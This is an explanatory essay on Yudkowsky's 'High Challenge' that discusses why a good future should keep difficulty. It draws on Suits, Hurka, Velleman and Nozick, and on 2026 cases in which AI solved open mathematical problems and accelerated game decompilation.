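# Yudkowsky's "High Challenge": why a good future should not remove all difficulty

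## The essay and the computer game that ends at "YOU WIN"

"High Challenge" is a short essay by the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on why a good future should keep some of its difficulty. It begins with a hypothetical computer game whose designers keep making it easier, on the theory that an easier game is more fun, until the player has nothing to do but look at the words "YOU WIN". Almost nobody would want that game. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of a life, and that a world in which machines produce every result for people would lack something that makes lives good.

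Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit for AI research, in 2000, and many people now know him for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. He published "High Challenge" on 19 December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, where he was then writing an essay nearly every day. The essay later moved to the community site LessWrong, where the *Fun Theory* page lists it with 84 points from readers and 76 comments as of early 2026. That is more points than most essays in the series have, but far fewer than the 148 for Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2". "High Challenge" also appears in his 2015 book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, which collects 333 essays in twenty-six sequences. In the online edition, Read the Sequences, it comes between "Sympathetic Minds" and "Serious Stories" in the *Value Theory Sequence*.

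### What Fun Theory was for

The essay belongs to a series on Fun Theory, Yudkowsky's name for the study of what would make life worth living in a future without today's hardships. In *Ends*, an introduction to the part of the book that contains the essay, Bensinger says the subject includes the government and moral code people would ideally live under, the adventures they would go on, and the music they would write. The aim is a eutopia ("good place"), a future that people would want to live in rather than one that only sounds good when announced.

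In "Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun", George Orwell complained that nobody wants to live in the tidy, rational utopias of writers like H. G. Wells, and that the wish to avoid them had become a political motive. He thought Christian accounts of Heaven were no more appealing, since writers either call it indescribable or fill it with gold, precious stones and endless hymns.

Yudkowsky treated this as a practical problem. In *The Uses of Fun (Theory)* (January 2009), he argued that people lose the motivation to build a future if every picture of it looks like a terrible place to live. He also wanted to answer Leon Kass and others on President Bush's bioethics council, who thought that much longer lives would be a bad thing, and the novelist Susan Ertz, who had a well-known quip about people who long for immortality but can't fill a rainy Sunday afternoon. Philosophers had already found holes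 in such arguments, but Yudkowsky wanted a counterexample, a future with enough in it to do. He also wanted one to use against theodicy, the attempt to explain why a good God permits evil. If a believer says that hardship teaches self-reliance, a critic can respond by describing a world that is kinder than this one and also a better place to learn self-reliance.

Yudkowsky also expected that people might one day build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. He called one whose goals are good for humanity a Friendly AI. He rejected the common assumption that any advanced mind would care about challenge and novelty, since an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would have no use for either. If the future is to contain worthwhile challenges, whoever builds a superintelligence has to know beforehand that such challenges matter.

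Arguments in the series rest on reflective endorsement, which means asking whether you would want something for yourself and for others after thinking it over. Yudkowsky appeals to neither God nor evolution, and in "High Challenge" he writes that "it's human nature" justifies nothing by itself. He is at least candid about where the theory gets its authority, but if a reader thinks it over and decides that a very long rest would suit them fine, he can do little more than ask them to think again.

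In "Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun", posted two days before "High Challenge", Yudkowsky warned against judging a future by the moment of hearing the good news. His summary in *31 Laws of Fun* (January 2009) gives the example of a poor, tired peasant who learns that in Heaven nobody has to work and the streets are gold. The news is wonderful, but Heaven might not be so much fun two months later. Yudkowsky suggests instead imagining a typical day for someone who has been there for a while. "You'll never have to work again" is the same kind of news, and most people hear it while they still have a job.

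Yudkowsky's earlier page *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), which the later series replaced, proposed that solving complex and novel problems could stay fun forever. "Complex Novelty", from 20 December 2008, discusses whether minds that keep getting smarter would run out of new things to learn. *31 Laws of Fun* summarizes the series as advice for people who want to imagine a better world, and the lesson of "High Challenge" is third on its list.

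### How the game gets easier

Yudkowsky's argument about the game is a regress, in which each step looks like a reasonable fix for the step before:

1. Machines do all the work, engineering included. People own the capital and never lift a finger.
2. That sounds boring, so people play computer games, much better ones than ours.
3. Any modern game contains tasks that take effort. (Yudkowsky means ten minutes of effort here, not ten years.)
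4. So people get programs that help them play, and that take over when they are stuck or bored.
5. Now one programmer is working to make the game hard and another to make it easy, which is a waste. Better to make it easy from the start. People play to get gold and experience points, so an easier game gives them more gold per hour and must be more fun.
6. Carry on like this and the player ends up staring at a screen with "YOU WIN" on it, for ever. Perhaps someone builds a robot to do that too.

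Yudkowsky introduces the premise about gold in order to refute it. If the fun of a game were simply its gold per hour, making the game easier could never make it worse, and the best possible game would give the player everything at once. Anyone who finds the final "YOU WIN" screen absurd has to reject the premise. Bensinger describes the ordinary intuition that players want to enjoy the process and generally don't want to skip ahead to the announcement that they have won.

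Some of the regress had already begun by 2008. One commenter on the essay said that players of World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game, used add-ons such as Auctioneer, which shows average prices to help them trade far more effectively. Another linked to Progress Quest, a parody in which you create a character and then watch the program play by itself.

Several readers responded to the premise about gold. One "recoiled in disgust" at it, despite seeing that Yudkowsky had introduced it in order to reject it. This reader wrote that plenty of people have no interest in raising a number in a computer. The reader played to improve, and had the most fun just after becoming good enough to beat something they couldn't beat before. They refused to play multiplayer games in which characters keep their gains, because those games turn into grinding, the repetition of dull tasks for rewards. Another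 commenter agreed that fun requires the possibility of failure, and also wanted to actually fail, repeatedly, until they got good.

All of this supports Yudkowsky, but one reader's account is awkward for his argument. The reader had spent just over 1,000 hours on World of Warcraft in three years, and thought the steady trickle of points, gold and new items was a large part of the pleasure. Playing seemed to this reader akin to wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres. Games like Cookie Clicker (2013), in which numbers go up with very little input from the player, have since found large audiences. So "nobody plays for the points" is too strong. The regress shows only that points are not the sole reason people play.

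The example also leaves open what else people play for. The "YOU WIN" screen has no difficulty, but it also has no story, no other players and nothing to explore, and the player might miss any of these. Showing that difficulty is what's missing would require comparing two games that differ only in difficulty. Casual evidence on that is mixed, since some people enjoy a story-heavy game more on its easiest setting. And even if a game with no difficulty is awful, making a game easier can still improve it, because some games are too hard. Yudkowsky allows for this when he summarizes the idea in *31 Laws of Fun*, saying only that making a video game easier "doesn't always improve it".

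One commenter joked that in a modern game you start out immortal, with fists the size of a boulder, beat up some mean-looking bad guys, and win. On this view, the industry already sells "YOU WIN", spread out over time. If that's right, players may want the appearance of difficulty more than difficulty itself, and the regress doesn't give a reason against providing it.

### Low-quality and high-quality work

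Yudkowsky suggests that computer games are synthetic work. If machines abolish work and people then fill their days with an imitation of it, a step seems wasted. He grants that present-day games are better than work at reducing stress and holding people's attention, but he thinks they are also more artificial and isolating. He proposes that we stop talking about getting rid of work and talk instead about removing low-quality work to make way for high-quality work.

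A commenter in 2025, who broadly agreed with the essay's conclusions, rejected this step, writing that games and work have a few points in common but huge differences. That seems right, since you can stop playing when you like and nobody goes hungry if you lose. But the objection only affects the complaint about the wasted step. The regress depends on games taking effort, whether or not they are work.

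The essay has no very good answer to a harder question that a reader asked in 2008: if all the important work is getting done anyway, why not waste some effort, so long as it's fun? Yudkowsky's remark about isolation looks doubtful for World of Warcraft, where up to forty players go on organised raids together. One commenter's friend planned his evenings around these raids.

The bigger gap is that Yudkowsky never defines the two kinds of work. One commenter suggested that work just is whatever you'd rather have someone else do for you, such as cleaning the toilet. "High-quality work" is then close to a contradiction, and we should get rid of the lot. Another proposed dropping the words "work" and "play" and asking instead what each activity costs and what good it does. That helps. Hardly anyone would feel a loss if a machine took over the toilet, whereas a mathematician might well feel one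 if a machine took over the theorem. So one could call work low-quality when the result is its whole point, and high-quality when you'd be sorry to hand it over even if the result came out the same. (Yudkowsky separates valuing a state of the world from valuing the whole course of events that leads to it, a distinction that does most of its work in his next case, the cancer cure.)

Unfortunately, in the future he describes, machines are better at the high-quality work too. People could still do engineering alongside a superintelligence that outdoes every human engineer, but their work would be unnecessary. Choosing to do something in a harder way than you need to is very close to how one philosopher had already defined playing a game.

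### Suits's Utopia

Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper: Games, Life and Utopia* (1978) is a philosophical dialogue whose hero is the idle grasshopper from Aesop's fable. Yudkowsky doesn't mention the book, though part of it starts from the same prophecy about machines. Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The full definition has three parts. A game has a goal that you can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole in golf. Its rules forbid the efficient ways of reaching that goal, such as walking over and dropping the ball in. And the players accept the rules because they want the activity that the rules make possible.

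One of the essay's commenters had learned this from experience. After about a year in an online game, they were writing complex scripts so that bots could do the boring parts. It struck them as odd that an extraordinarily efficient way of doing things is an invention in the real world but cheating in a game.

If Suits is right, the regress has a problem apart from whether the game stays fun. Helper programs remove obstacles, and once the last obstacle is gone, there is no game left. Winning at golf, for example, means getting the ball into the hole by the permitted means, despite the difficulties they impose. A player who faced no obstacles hasn't won, so the words "YOU WIN" are false.

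Suits then imagines a Utopia in which machines supply every good on demand and people have got over their psychological troubles. John Striver grows bored there and decides to build houses. Anyone can have a house by asking for one, so building one by hand is a voluntary attempt to overcome an unnecessary obstacle, and Striver is playing a game. So is William Seeker, who wants to work on scientific problems although the answers are already on file. The Grasshopper concludes that game-playing is the only thing left to do in Utopia. He means this as praise, because he thinks games are what we would do if we didn't have to do anything, and are therefore the purpose of all the necessary work that came before.

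Suits and Yudkowsky agree that people with no needs would seek out effort, but they disagree about what to call it. Yudkowsky treats games as a poor substitute for high-quality work. Suits would answer that once machines are capable enough, high-quality work is itself a game, even if the people doing it don't see it that way.

Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which the Strivers and Seekers decide that if their lives are merely games, they are hardly worth living. They convince themselves that houses made by people are more valuable and that long-solved problems need solving again, and they eventually outlaw the machines. The Grasshopper describes this as self-delusion, and their new beliefs about houses are indeed false. But by Yudkowsky's test their dissatisfaction still counts for something, because they thought about a life of nothing but games and didn't want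 it.

### Is difficulty good, or is play?

Suits's definition doesn't settle what makes games worth playing. The philosopher of games C. Thi Nguyen points out in *Defending Games* (2021) that Suits was a pluralist on this question and didn't try to give a unified account. Hurka and Tasioulas did look for the central good in games in their paired papers, *Games and the Good* (2006), but reached different answers.

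Thomas Hurka holds that difficult activities are good as such, and a game's goal and rules together make success difficult. He is mostly interested in difficulty that comes from complexity, as when a chess player has to fit many small aims together under larger ones. He finds a further good in the players' attitude, because someone who takes up a game for its difficulty is choosing a good activity for the property that makes it good. Since a ball in a hole is worth nothing in itself, the value of golf has to lie entirely in the process, "journey rather than destination". Hurka calls this a modern view of value and contrasts it with Aristotle's, on which an activity that aims at something beyond itself gets its worth from that further thing.

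Hurka's account supplies a criterion that Yudkowsky's proposal was missing, the complexity of the work. Complexity would distinguish high-quality work from low-quality work in many cases where effort alone would not. For example, killing the same monster four hundred times for gold takes plenty of effort but has hardly any structure, while planning a raid for forty people has a great deal of structure. Yudkowsky had come close to this idea in *Singularity Fun Theory*, where the fun comes from problems that break down into subproblems and sub-subproblems, with rewards along the way as well as at the end.

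The premise that difficulty is good as such is open to doubt. Snakes and Ladders has no difficulty, since the dice decide everything, yet children get something out of it. John Tasioulas can explain this naturally, because he argues in his reply to Hurka that the primary good internal to game-playing is play, not achievement. On his view, the "YOU WIN" screen is bad because nobody is playing, and a very easy game among friends might be fine. Hurka would have to say that the easy game lacks the good that matters most in games. Yudkowsky's example can't decide between these views, because his screen removes both play and difficulty.

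According to *Games and the Good Life*, a later article on their exchange, the two philosophers disagree about what it is to play a game, but both accept that play and achievement can be worth having for their own sake. *Games and the Good Life* defends a pluralist view on which games can be good in both ways. As Hurka reads Nguyen, another central value of games is the aesthetic experience of your own agency, of the elegance or harmony in what you do, though Nguyen doesn't claim that it's the only one.

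If games are good in several ways, the case for difficulty is weaker but easier to believe. People can get some of what they want from games and work only when the thing is hard, and a future without difficulty would lose that part, though it might keep much else. How much the loss matters depends on what people would endorse on reflection. Someone who would gladly play Snakes and Ladders with friends for a century has little reason to fear an easy future, but most people, if they pictured an ordinary day in its second year, would probably want something harder to do.

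## The cancer cure: when the result matters more than the effort

Even if effort is part of what makes a life good, Yudkowsky argues, people need not turn down help just because they could eventually do the work themselves. He imagines that you have worked for twenty years on a cure for cancer, learning new skills and making friends and allies along the way. If an alien superintelligence then offers you a finished cure for thirty dollars, he says you should "shut up and take it".

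Cancer's death toll supports Yudkowsky's view. According to *Global cancer statistics 2024* (2026), from the World Health Organization's cancer research agency (IARC), 9.8 million people died from cancer in 2024. Suppose you are one year from finishing your own cure and certain to succeed. Turning the alien down could then lead to 9.8 million deaths in exchange for the satisfaction of finishing. If you were one day from finishing, it could still lead to more than 26,000 deaths, the daily toll given in WHO and IARC's *WHO calls for urgent action* (2026).

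These are upper limits, since a cure takes time to reach people. WHO and IARC report that the twenty highest-priority cancer medicines are only 9% to 54% available in poorer countries. But even if the alien's cure saved just one in a hundred of those patients in its first year, it would save 98,000 people.

Yudkowsky says that the suffering of even a single cancer patient outweighs any fun you might have in solving the problem. This is a stronger claim than he needs to justify buying the cure. Taken literally, it would seem to forbid a cancer researcher from ever taking a weekend off.

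### Outcomes, sums and histories

Yudkowsky explains the case by distinguishing "3D" valuations from "4D" ones, where the fourth dimension is time. To make this precise, write the successive states of the world as s_0, s_1, and so on up to s_T, the last moment you care about. There are then at least three ways to put a value on what happens:

- An outcome valuation, u(s_T), looks only at the final state. "There is no more cancer" is a judgement of this kind.
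- A sum of momentary values, v(s_0) + v(s_1) + ... + v(s_T), scores each moment separately and adds up the scores.
- A history valuation, U(s_0, ..., s_T), looks at the whole sequence, including how one state led to another.

Strictly speaking, the first two are special cases of the third, because U can depend only on the last state or simply add up the value of each moment. The interesting history valuations are the ones that do neither.

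Adding up the value of every moment ignores how the moments are related. If four years of someone's life are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, the total is 10. It is still 10 if the years come in reverse order, or if the good fourth year has nothing to do with the hard first one.

Yudkowsky puts the cancer cure in the 3D group: you want "no cancer" to go from false to true, and you don't care about the journey. His own example doesn't quite fit. If s_T is the state of the world in 2100, a cure this year and a cure in twenty years both lead to a world without cancer, so u(s_T) gives you no reason to hurry. You should buy the cure today because people will die in the meantime, and counting those deaths requires something like the sum. His conclusion still holds, because a patient's recovery is worth the same to the patient no matter who found the cure.

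### Goals you can finish

Another limitation of outcome goals is that you can achieve them, "and then you're done". This is Yudkowsky's main reason for bringing up the distinction. Once the world has the property you wanted, u is at its maximum and you can only keep it there. He thinks curing cancer is well worth doing now but isn't a plausible goal for a galactic civilization. For the long run, he wants goals that are good to pursue, not just good to satisfy.

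"High Challenge" reminded one reader of James Carse's book *Finite and Infinite Games*. A game of basketball ends after an hour with a winner and a loser, but the sport of basketball continues.

You could go from one finishable goal to the next, taking up heart disease after cancer, for as long as there were goals left. But the series of projects would then be what motivates you, and valuing that series already means valuing a history.

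The argument also depends on people living very long lives. Someone who spends forty years on a cure and dies a year after finishing it has found plenty of meaning in a goal that can be finished. Someone with another thousand years to live would find it much harder to decide what to do next. But a goal isn't good just because it never ends, since counting upwards never ends and would be a poor way to spend eternity.

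### The same memories, earned or implanted

One commenter doubted that the distinction was meaningful, because our memories are physically stored in our brains and so are already part of the final state. The commenter asked why we shouldn't just value a 3D state that includes memories of the past.

To test this, imagine two violinists. Anna has practised for twenty years. Boris spent those years on something else that he enjoyed just as much. Last night a surgeon replaced his memories with a copy of Anna's and gave him her skill. Their brains are now exactly alike, so if we value only their present states, we must rank them equally. We must also rank them equally if we add up the enjoyment in their lives, since Boris enjoyed his years as much as Anna enjoyed hers. If you would still rather have Anna's life, you care about how a person came to be who they are.

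You might reply that what's wrong with Boris's life is that he has lost twenty years of real memories. But nothing in his present brain records that loss either. (Whether it matters that his new memories are false is a question about reality, which Yudkowsky's race example raises more directly.)

The commenter can avoid this objection formally by defining a "state" to include a complete record of everything before it, h_T = (s_0, ..., s_T). Any history valuation U then becomes a state valuation if we give h_T the value U(s_0, ..., s_T). This is correct, but it only moves the history inside the state. Human memory isn't a complete record and, as Boris shows, it can be wrong.

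A cleverer version of the same reply appeals to physics. If the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, the exact state of the universe today fixes its entire past, so Anna's world and Boris's must differ somewhere, perhaps in the positions of some air molecules. But nobody prefers Anna's life because of the air molecules. People care about what happened, and the molecules would only be evidence of it.

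### Uphill and downhill lives

In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), the philosopher J. David Velleman had already argued that the value of a life isn't the sum of its moments. He imagines one life that starts in deprivation and climbs to success and a peaceful retirement, and another that starts in bliss and slides into misery. Even if both contain the same amount of momentary well-being, he thinks most people would judge the improving life better. His argument needs this judgement only to be reasonable, not correct, because adding up the moments would rule it out from the start.

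He also points out that if we judged a life by adding up its good years, a happy childhood would be like money in the bank. After the first few chapters of a biography, you could announce that its subject was "already fifteen years to the good", but nobody reads biographies that way.

One could fix the sum so far by giving later years more weight, roughly as the philosopher Michael Slote had proposed, but Velleman thinks this misses the point. Take a politician who struggles for years and then either wins high office or wins the lottery and retires young. He might be equally well off at every moment in both versions, but the election makes his struggles worthwhile, while the lottery makes them unnecessary. If that difference affects how good his life is, its value can't be calculated from v(s_0), ..., v(s_T) alone, even if the formula accounts for their order. You also need to know what happened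 and how the events were connected.

The alien's cure is a winning lottery ticket of this kind. It makes the researcher's twenty years of work unnecessary, and on Velleman's view her life could be worse for that even if she is just as happy as she would have been after finishing the job. She should still buy the cure, even though she gives up something real. Velleman thinks that some bad turns in a life story can't be offset by any amount of momentary well-being, but he is talking about trade-offs within one person's life. His argument doesn't justify improving her own story by letting other people die.

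A later book chapter, also called *Well-Being and Time*, argues instead that we should judge a whole life by adding up the good and subtracting the bad, and that the story matters only when it affects our experience. On this view, a researcher who feels fine has lost nothing, and Anna and Boris are equally well off. The dispute seems hard to settle because each side, like Yudkowsky, relies on judgements that seem right to it on reflection.

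### Why have a destination at all?

A commenter who likes baking fruitcakes asked why the journey needs to go anywhere if it has value of its own. They enjoy mixing the ingredients and licking the bowl, and they happily join in when their mother is baking, although she's better at it and there will be a cake either way. They suspected they would be just as happy to swap the finished cake for a neighbour's cheesecake. So if nanomachines could make perfect fruitcakes on demand, why not keep baking, treat the process as the goal, and let machines take care of any goals that were actually important?

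Much of this is right, and it fits Hurka's view that pursuing a worthless goal can be a worthwhile activity. But the baker still needs to be trying to make a fruitcake, because without that aim there would be no right amount of flour and no such thing as taking the cake out too early. The result can be worth very little, as long as aiming for it makes some ways of doing the activity right and others wrong.

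Another reader loves crocheting and doesn't care about owning anything crocheted, but the result still matters to them. Whatever they make "has to be pretty", because they don't enjoy crocheting ugly things. They also hated destroying finished pieces, and eventually gave them to their grandmother, who likes doilies.

The baker's plan to leave the important goals to machines is harder to assess using the example of baking, because fruitcake was never very important. Some people love working on goals they also think are important, and in 2026 AI reached some of those goals before they did.

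### The open problems of mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 mathematical problems. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard optimization problems. Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Pagel writes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) that the formal proof is about 17 million lines of code.

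Yuen, a researcher in quantum information, proved a weaker form of a theorem about "quantum parallel repetition" in 2016 and always meant to come back for the stronger form. OpenAI's AI proved it first. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) says that he deeply cares about the answers to questions like this and is excited to see what else AI will teach him. The result has that value for him no matter who proves it. But he also describes the nights and weekends he spent on the subject as a graduate student, when he learned that he could solve hard problems. He writes, "I wouldn't want to trade that experience for anything".

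AI hasn't made those years superfluous. Yuen is gratified that its proof starts where his own paper left off, so in Velleman's terms his early work looks like a good investment. But he has lost the chance to finish the problem himself. He also asks what happens once AI has answered the handful of favourite problems he has spent fifteen years thinking about, since "it's not so easy to find a favorite problem". This is Yudkowsky's worry about finishable goals, and Yuen's remark suggests that moving on to the next one is harder than it sounds.

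Other mathematicians made similar distinctions. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Nicholas Williams welcomes the many new facts but says it "feels sad for those of us who like to solve problems". Henry Wilton describes open problems as a resource, built up by mathematicians over decades or centuries, that gave them long-term goals and a way to measure progress. On his account, the problems were useful partly because they were still open.

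Many mathematicians would say that a theorem alone was never the whole result. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (Xena, 2026) gives an example from the Fields Medalist Peter Scholze. An earlier record-breaking elliptic curve (a kind of equation that number theorists study) came with a geometric explanation, but the newest records came with only equations. Scholze said, "We didn't *learn* anything really".

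Some people on social media suspect mathematicians of moving the goalposts. Xena replies that experts have known for decades that the best theorems bring new understanding, which seems fair. But understanding is also an outcome, and AI can help supply it. Gasarch (2026) mentions in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that his co-blogger asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one.

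Even so, nobody can understand a proof for you. Yuen expected to need perhaps an afternoon to check the new proof's calculations, and he didn't yet know why anyone would have thought of the approach. Much of his happy struggle as a student had also gone into understanding a theorem that someone else had already proved. People can still make that sort of effort, but they may no longer be able to prove a result first, which they evidently care about. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof. They may have wanted the credit, but credit for a result also depends on who proved it first.

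The argument from the cancer cure doesn't carry over easily to mathematics, because hardly anyone suffers while a conjecture stays open. Xena reports that an advisory group of senior mathematicians asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on their private models. Members of the Association for Human Mathematics can go further and give up AI in their research entirely, which would put them close to the position of Suits's William Seeker, whose problems are already solved.

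But the grief is far from universal. Xena's author wakes up every morning excited about the future of the field. In messages that Aaronson published, Moshkovitz called the Unique Games paper "horribly written" but could imagine a future that's "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could help check and carry out. In that future, AI would make some of the work easier and leave people a part they'd be sorry to hand over.

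### Rebuilding old video games

Some hobbyists spend their free time on "matching decompilation", which means rewriting the lost or secret source code of an old video game until it produces exactly the same program as the original. This used to take a group of volunteers years for a moderately sized game. The website decomp.dev, founded in 2024, tracked their projects with progress bars. On 15 October 2026 its pseudonymous administrator, Encounter, announced that it was shutting down because AI had broken the community side of the work. (What closed was the public index of projects, according to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*.)

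Much of the value of decompiling a game lies in the result. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, lists speedrunners who look for glitches, archivists who want to recreate lost code, and fans who want to run *Super Mario 64* on a PC. For them, faster decompilation is mostly better. The programmer Simon Willison describes one hobbyist who used Claude to enormously speed up his work on *Snowboard Kids 2* and doesn't seem to have felt cheated. But Koebler adds that some people decompile games just for the challenge.

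Encounter accepts that AI can speed up the work when people guide it well, but objects to what happened to the pursuit. In the statement Koebler quotes, Encounter says the progress bars used to keep people going because each tiny gain "took real human effort", but have now become "a hollow numbers game" for people who want to "make number go up". This helps with the awkward case of the World of Warcraft player who enjoyed steadily gaining points. Watching a number rise can be a real pleasure, but for Encounter at least, that pleasure depended on the effort it took to raise it.

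The example is an imperfect test because Encounter also objects to some of the results. Opportunists raced to release "barely-functional" versions of games that volunteers were still working on, or copied the volunteers' code and had AI finish it. That could also annoy someone who cared only about outcomes.

AI also doesn't prevent anyone from decompiling a game by hand. A hobbyist who wants only the puzzle can pick an old cartridge and ignore the internet. But they can no longer easily get a public record of their effort, since Encounter found it impossible to track which projects were mainly done by people.

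## The race: real opponents, your own skill and someone to experience it

Encounter's complaint about the progress bars was really about what made the numbers rise. Yudkowsky ends "High Challenge" with a related example, a race along a track. He writes that you need genuine opponents and "a real chance to win or lose". It also matters that you run with your own skill and willpower, "not just pressing a button that says 'Win'", and that you, a sentient being, experience the race. The essay's last words are "the journey, the destination and the traveler".

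### Taking the race apart

Suppose the other runners are robots, built to look human and to finish just behind you. You still run hard, and any personal best you set is real, but you haven't beaten anybody. How much that matters depends on why you race. Someone who only cares about their time has lost very little, while someone who trained all winter to beat a particular rival has lost nearly everything they were racing for.

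The rivals could also be real people who have agreed to let you win, but then you would have no real chance of losing. For Yudkowsky, a real chance requires only that no "external optimization process" has picked you as the winner, so a race can qualify even if the laws of physics settled the result long ago. The result of such a race still depends on how everyone runs, and you would have lost if you had jogged, whereas in the arranged race you could have jogged and still won. A good race also needs opponents of roughly your own ability, since an Olympic sprinter racing a class of ten-year-olds has no real chance of losing even if nobody has fixed the race.

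Yudkowsky mentions the "Win" button in only half a sentence and doesn't say who built it or how it works. Your rivals may be real, and pressing the button really does make you win, but the win doesn't depend on your skill, since anyone could have pressed it. *31 Laws of Fun* adds that such a button can do harm even if you never press it, because a way round a challenge "makes the challenge feel less real". That's plausible for a game with a skip button, but less obvious for mountains, since plenty of people walk up Snowdon despite the railway to the top.

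Finally, imagine a computer that runs a bare imitation of the race trillions of times a second, with nobody conscious inside it. Each run has a winner, but winning isn't good for anyone. Hardly anyone would dispute this, because even someone who thinks only happiness matters needs somebody there to be happy.

### Nozick's machines

The best-known argument of this kind is much older than Yudkowsky's. In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) asked whether you would plug into a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years you would come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose your next two years of experiences from a large library. The passage takes up only four paragraphs of his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*,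 but *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) calls it perhaps the most widely discussed in the book.

A runner in the tank could have a whole career of thrilling races. But she would have no opponents and wouldn't be running, so the machine keeps only the experience and removes the real contest and the use of her own skill.

Nozick thinks we wouldn't plug into the experience machine, and he suggests three reasons. We want to do certain things as well as experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in the tank is "an indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind. And the machine confines us to a world that people have made.

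Yudkowsky's race doesn't depend on that last reason. Two people can have a real contest in a virtual world, as online gamers do. When Nozick returned to the subject in 1989, he considered a shared machine that gives everybody a coordinated part of the same illusion. He found it less objectionable than the solitary machine, but still objectionable. He also thought that people on the machine wouldn't make any choices. If they could, the machine would be close to an online game, which can have real opponents, real skill and people who enjoy it.

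Nozick's less famous result machine takes away something different. It "produces in the world any result you would produce", so the medal is real and your rivals really did lose, but you did none of the running. This sounds like the "Win" button, with one difference. The machine produces only what you *would* have produced, so a slow runner who uses it comes last. Her result still reflects her ability. If you dislike the result machine nearly as much as the button, you must want to do the running yourself, and it isn't enough for the results to be the ones you deserve. (For the washing-up, of course, a result machine would be excellent.)

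In between, Nozick describes a transformation machine, which turns you into whatever sort of person you'd like to be. It could make you a fast runner overnight, much as the surgeon made Boris a violinist. Nozick says surely nobody would use it and then plug into the experience machine, but he doesn't say whether it would be all right to use it and then go for a run.

### The joy of discovery in a pill

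Yudkowsky had argued in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (November 2007) that people may value things outside their own minds. He had once met the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't take them. Stock replied that they would be so much fun that real science couldn't compete, and Yudkowsky said that in that case he'd make sure never to take them.

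The essay's main argument is that to reduce all value to happiness, you'd have to show that happiness is the only consequence that ever counts. Getting what we want usually makes us happier, but a consequence of an action needn't be the reason for it. If Yudkowsky takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post, he'll feel less pain, but he may mainly want to finish the post.

Yudkowsky also thinks experience matters. He would see no value in a screensaver that produced beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody ever saw them. He thinks a scientific discovery has its full value only if it is genuine and somebody takes joy in it.

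The ibuprofen example rules out a bad inference, but it doesn't show that anything besides happiness is valuable. Yudkowsky relies on his reaction to the pill for that. One commenter doubted that the pill would work, because "your mental tongue would probe for your accomplishment and find nothing". If that's right, the pill would have to be a small experience machine that supplies a false memory of a discovery along with the joy.

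A commenter called Toby gave the most careful reply. Toby agreed that people don't aim only at happiness, but said Yudkowsky had shown only what he *would* do, not what he *should* do. You might fight to avoid the pill and still be better off if somebody slipped it into your drink. This ignores the benefits your real discoveries would bring to others. Toby was a hedonist about well-being, someone who thinks that only happiness, broadly understood, makes a person's life go well.

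Toby argued that we wouldn't want most things, such as ice cream, if they brought us no happiness. People who insist they'd still want knowledge, for example, are probably still imagining that it makes them happy. But you can leave the happiness in, as with Anna and Boris, and still prefer the life of a runner who won fairly to that of an equally happy runner whose rivals secretly let her win.

Toby would reply that things that never affect a person's mental states can't make their life go better or worse, which is the central point in dispute. In 1989 Nozick imagined a man who never finds out that his friends mock the art they praise to his face, that his apparently faithful partner has affairs, and that his children detest him. Few people would call this a wonderful life or want it for their children. Nozick thinks this is because the man wants the admiration, fidelity and love to be real,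 and takes pleasure in them because he thinks they are.

Toby also worried about the rival view that a life goes well when the person gets what they prefer. A husband and wife each want the other's life to go well, so their interests might count twice as much as a single person's. And people can want a Ferrari because they wrongly think it's safer. Toby thought that once you threw out all the unsuitable preferences, you'd be back at hedonism. But a runner's wish to have really beaten her rivals is about her own life and needn't rest on a mistake, so neither problem is a reason to throw it out.

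Another commenter asked Toby whether maximizing total happiness would mean turning the universe into computers that run the same program of a person in ultimate bliss over and over. That universe would have someone to experience it, but it would have none of the other things Yudkowsky asks for.

### Passive bliss

In "High Challenge", Yudkowsky asks the same question about individuals. If we want a valuable process that goes on for ever, why should it consist of doing things rather than passive experience, as in what he calls the Buddhist Heaven?

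Yudkowsky first says that he isn't sure how to build a passively experiencing mind. Even when you lie on your bed and make no effort to think, your brain is busy with the kinds of problems it evolved to solve. He wonders how much of the brain outside the pleasure centres you could remove and still have somebody who feels pleasure. He then sets that question aside and gives a "much simpler answer": "I wouldn't actually prefer to be a passive experiencer."

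That is a statement of preference, and it gives a reason only to people who share the preference. Yudkowsky calls it a justification because he doesn't wish to become a happy blob. But someone who does wish to become one could use the same argument.

Nozick wrote that contact with reality "is important whether or not we desire it", and that we desire it because it is important. He therefore denied that the experience machine is bad merely because it doesn't give us what we desire. This would give him a reply to the would-be blob, but he'd need to explain how we know that contact with reality is important, if not through our own reactions to cases like the machine.

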